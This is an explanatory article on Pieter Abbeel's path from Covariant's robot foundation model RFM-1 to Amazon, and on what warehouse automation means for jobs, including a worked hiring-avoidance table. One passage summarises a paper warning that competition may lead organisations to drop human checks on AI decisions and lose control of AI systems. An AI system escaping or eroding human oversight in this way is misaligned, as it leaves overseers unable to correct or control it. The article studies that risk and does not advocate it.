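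Abbeel's main argument in 2022 for automating warehouse and factory work was safety, but the evidence on safety is mixed. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Wu's study found that robots reduced workplace injuries. But George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran in which warehouse automation changed the risks workers face without making the work safer overall. Robots can take over dangerous tasks, as Abbeel said, but the work left to people can injure them in other ways.

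Beane did not think that bot tending had to be dull. Companies cited a labor shortage as a reason to buy robots. Beane told Retail Brew that because they were competing hard for workers, they also had a good reason to find ways of automating that improved the work as well as raising productivity.

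## General-purpose robot models and the move to Amazon, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Covariant introduced RFM-1, a robot foundation model (a large neural network trained on broad data and meant to serve many robots and tasks). The Covariant Brain had already put every arm on one shared network. RFM-1 added language and video, so a person could tell a robot what to do in ordinary words.

### A robot that asks for tips

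Covariant trained the model on years of data from its picking robots at customers such as Crate & Barrel and Bonprix, and on words and videos from the internet. Chen and Abbeel demonstrated it to MIT Technology Review for *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn* (2024). Users can prompt it with text, images, video, robot instructions or measurements. The robot can pick the tennis balls out of a bin of sports equipment when a user provides a picture of the bin and asks for them. The model can also generate an image of the bin without the balls, or a video of how the robot will look doing the job.

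These images are predictions, and a prediction of failure can be useful. If the model predicts a poor grasp, it may generate a message reporting the problem and requesting tips. A person might tell it to use eight suction cups instead of six.

In 2021 Abbeel had described robots that did the wrong thing when they should have called for help. A robot that asks first would need much less supervision. If fixing a failed pick takes a minute and typing a hint takes ten seconds, one person could look after six times as many robots, assuming each robot has the same number of difficult picks. This works only if the model can tell when it is about to fail.

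In the demonstration, when the reporter asked the robot to "return the banana to Tote Two," it picked up a sponge, an apple and several other items before the banana. Chen said that the model did not understand the new concept, and that it might not work well yet where it lacked good training data.

The article's only remark about labor comes from the reporter, who does not attribute it to Chen or Abbeel. The reporter wrote that RFM-1 was a step toward worksites where managers could give orders in human language "without concern for the limitations of human labor." The imagined order was for 600 meal kits and ended with an instruction to take no breaks. This advantage has little to do with a labor shortage, since a manager with a full staff might also like workers who never need a break.

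Lerrel Pinto, a robotics researcher at New York University with no ties to Covariant, told MIT Technology Review that deploying such a model at scale was an impressive feat. He cautioned that Covariant still needed enough data to make the robot useful outside the lab. He expected the good models to come from groups that already had large amounts of robot data or could generate it. Covariant planned to generate some by having the model make videos and then training it on them. "Training on that will be a reality," Abbeel said, and he expected to be talking about it within half a year. The reporter worried that the model's errors might compound.

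### Beyond the unfilled picking job

Chen said the model could act as a "flexible brain to solve arbitrary robot tasks." A labor shortage cannot justify such a broad aim, because shortages are specific to certain jobs, places and rates of pay. Obeta's trouble finding pickers was a reason to buy a picking robot, but most manual jobs are already filled. A general-purpose robot would be worth buying wherever it worked better or more cheaply than a person, even if the job was already filled.

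A general model would also reduce an obstacle that Abbeel described in 2021, when he said that a robot needed a lot of new data for each new industry. If gathering the data costs $10 million, that is $10,000 per workstation across 1,000 workstations, which a buyer might accept. In a small trade with 50 workstations, it is $200,000 each, and the workers there are probably safe from automation for a while. If a general model needs only a tenth as much new data, the cost in the small trade falls to $20,000 per workstation. Robots could then displace workers in jobs that had been too few or too unusual to automate.

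Dream-1, which the startup Dream Labs released in October 2026, controls robots it was not trained on and performs tasks that nobody has demonstrated to it. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a user can connect a new two-armed robot with simple grippers and put it to work without demonstrations from that machine. The model's price starts at $3 an hour, and a capable pair of arms can cost as little as $2,000, roughly what Abbeel's lab had spent on parts for one Blue arm. A robot working at a third of a person's pace would need three hours of model time, or $9 at that price, to match an hour of human work. The owner would also pay for the hardware, repairs and mistakes.

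OpenAI's reasons for closing two robotics teams also show how much has changed. In 2021 it closed its robotics team because it lacked the data to train robots. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI disbanded a later team in November 2026 and moved the researchers elsewhere in the company because its general-purpose models had begun to run robots.

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of two robotics companies, expected slower progress. Before these newer models appeared, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "we do not have the ingredients" for robots to handle objects as people do. Hands can move in so many ways, he said, that robots would need vast numbers of examples as well as conventional engineering. He doubted that robot models would start to generalize within a year or so. Dream-1 now does generalize, but a model can cope with a new robot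 and still fall short of the 99.5% reliability at which Abbeel thought robots became profitable.

### The deal with Amazon

Covariant had years of picking data but only a small fleet of robots, far fewer than Amazon had. Under a deal made in August 2024, Covariant's three founders, Abbeel, Chen and Duan, went to work for Amazon. Amazon announced that they and a group of researchers and engineers, around a quarter of Covariant's employees, would join its Fulfillment Technologies & Robotics team. It also took a non-exclusive license to Covariant's robot foundation models, so Covariant could still use them for its other customers.

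Amazon did not buy Covariant, although journalists have since described the deal as an acquisition. Ted Stinson, formerly the chief operating officer, became chief executive and ran the company with Tianhao Zhang, the remaining founder. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* compared the arrangement with Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI, in which a large company gained a startup's people and technology without formally buying it. Outright purchases invite regulatory scrutiny, and earlier that year Amazon had abandoned its plan to buy the robot maker iRobot because of European antitrust concerns.

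The same item put Covariant's fleet at hundreds of robots and Amazon's at over 750,000, and said the deal would expand Covariant's installed base by several orders of magnitude. That is probably an overestimate for picking. In an interview published by Amazon, Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, counted more than 750,000 mobile robots and thousands of other systems that help move, sort, identify and package orders. The mobile robots do what Abbeel calls the legwork, and a model that has learned to grasp is little use to a machine without an arm. Going from hundreds of suitable robots to thousands would still be a large step, and Amazon's billions of orders a year could supply the kind of data that Pinto had said Covariant needed.

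The deal matters for jobs because people still did much of Amazon's picking. In its announcement, Amazon presented robots as a way to make operations safer and more efficient, and did not mention a labor shortage. Joseph Quinlivan, the vice president in charge of the team, spoke of "new ways for AI and robots to assist our operations employees."

### From warehouse robots to frontier models

Abbeel's work at Amazon has since expanded beyond warehouses. In December 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy told employees, in a memo published by Amazon, that Abbeel would lead the company's frontier model research team while continuing his work with the robotics team. The research team is part of Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organization and builds the base model, the general AI system from which Amazon develops its products. Amazon has also advertised research posts developing robot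 foundation models in its Frontier AI & Robotics group, according to its advertisement *Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)*.

By July 2026 Abbeel's group had become the center of Amazon's AI strategy. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* that Amazon was keeping most of its existing Nova models running with minimal resources and moving people and computing power to the group. The Next Web reported in *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* that a new flagship model was expected that autumn.

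Wilkins, a reporter, remarked that Covariant's work fitted "Amazon's push to automate everything it possibly can." The remark describes Amazon and doesn't show what Abbeel wants. Neither the 2024 deal announcement nor Jassy's memo quotes Abbeel.

Abbeel wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) with 24 co-authors. The paper, which discloses his stake in Covariant, appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the journal *Science* in May 2024, shortly before he moved to Amazon. He and his co-authors expect a massive increase in the use of AI as it matches and surpasses human workers in capability and cost-effectiveness. They think AI could raise living standards if people manage it carefully and distribute it fairly.

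The paper warns that people may lose control of the AI systems that replace workers, but it does not discuss unemployment. Once AI is faster and cheaper than people, companies, governments and militaries may have to use it widely to keep up with their rivals. Checking its decisions then becomes a large part of the remaining cost. If an AI decision costs one cent and a human check costs 50 cents, an organization that stops checking cuts its costs by 98%. Competitors that keep checking may not survive, so even cautious organizations come under pressure to stop.

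Warehouses also save money by reducing supervision, and Abbeel's reliability threshold was the point at which he thought they could do so safely. The paper describes how competition might lead organizations to cut supervision before AI systems have proved trustworthy. A robot that picks the wrong item does limited harm, but the systems in the paper might hold critical roles in society. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable AI in such roles, and developers to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable. They also call on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

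The paper has 25 authors, so it is poor evidence of what Abbeel considers most important. But he endorsed the view that AI could become cheaper than human workers in many kinds of work, which goes much further than anything he said about picking.

### A million robots and a similar number of people

On June 30, 2025, Amazon announced its millionth robot, which went to a warehouse in Japan. The announcement, which Field Technologies Online reprinted as *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025), also introduced DeepFleet, a model that directs robot traffic and was meant to improve travel times by 10%. Koetsier's *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (2026) put the fleet at well over a million robots by November 2026, and perhaps as many as 1.5 million. Amazon's worldwide operations employed roughly the same number of people.

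Most of the robots carry things, and several may bring goods to a single picker, so the two totals do not mean that each robot has replaced, or will replace, one person.

Amazon still finds it difficult to automate work done by hand. Church reports in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* that Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, gathers his team every Friday to watch videos of robots failing. One robot squeezes yogurt pouches too hard, and another knocks down ten shampoo bottles while taking one from a shelf. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by late February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025). The company said it would continue to use the underlying technology.

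Amazon's managers say the robots help its employees. Ofori Agboka, a senior human resources executive, said in a November 2026 interview that people who worked alongside the newer robots were "excited and energized." Koetsier also reported that the robots had contributed to a 43% fall in the rate of recordable incidents over six years, though the figure doesn't separate their contribution from that of other safety measures. Del Rey (2025) reported in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that Brady had dismissed the idea of a battle between robots and humans in the warehouses as a "myth."

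Amazon also says it has trained more than 700,000 employees since 2019, and that its advanced warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. The 30% applies only to those roles. If a warehouse with 2,000 employees had 100 technical staff, it would gain 30 jobs, but a 2% cut in the other 1,900 jobs would more than offset that gain.

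### Fewer jobs without layoffs

Leaked documents project that automation will let Amazon avoid hiring 160,000 workers in the United States by 2027, according to the job board Zero G Talent. The New York Times reported that robots might replace as many as 500,000 jobs over time, according to Reportify's *Amazon robotics chief*. Both pages are secondhand accounts of the leak, so the figures deserve some caution. The 14,000 corporate job cuts that Amazon announced around the same time were separate and are not included in either figure. Koetsier, summarizing the Agboka interview, also writes that automation could reduce future hiring, though Amazon's leaders insist that they will always need people.

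A company can reduce employment by leaving a job empty when someone quits, or by handling more orders without hiring the extra staff it would otherwise need. As a hypothetical example of how far this can go before anyone is laid off, a warehouse has 1,000 workers, 300 of whom leave each year, and its orders are about to grow by 10%.

| Labor saved per order | Workers needed next year | New hires | Hires avoided | Layoffs |
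|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 990 | 290 | 110 | 0 |
| 20% | 880 | 180 | 220 | 0 |
| 40% | 660 | 0 | 400 | 40 |

If the robots save 20% of the labor, the warehouse employs 120 fewer people than the year before and 220 fewer than it would have without them. Yet its managers could truthfully tell a reporter that it has laid off nobody and is still hiring. Layoffs begin only when the robots save more than about 36% of the labor in a single year. A slower rollout could eliminate many more jobs over several years without any layoffs.

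Amazon's workforce could therefore grow, shrink or stay the same under the projection of 160,000. The projection compares the company's plans with a future in which it automates less, and that future may include jobs that do not exist yet. It also does not measure the effect on employment elsewhere, since other firms may hire those workers or lose business to Amazon.

The harm falls mostly on people who would have applied for the jobs. They get no notice or severance pay, and a manager who reports that staff are excited about the robots has not heard from the would-be applicants. Church reported that Amazon says its robots will not replace human workers, but that its chief technologist refused to guarantee that all the jobs would remain.
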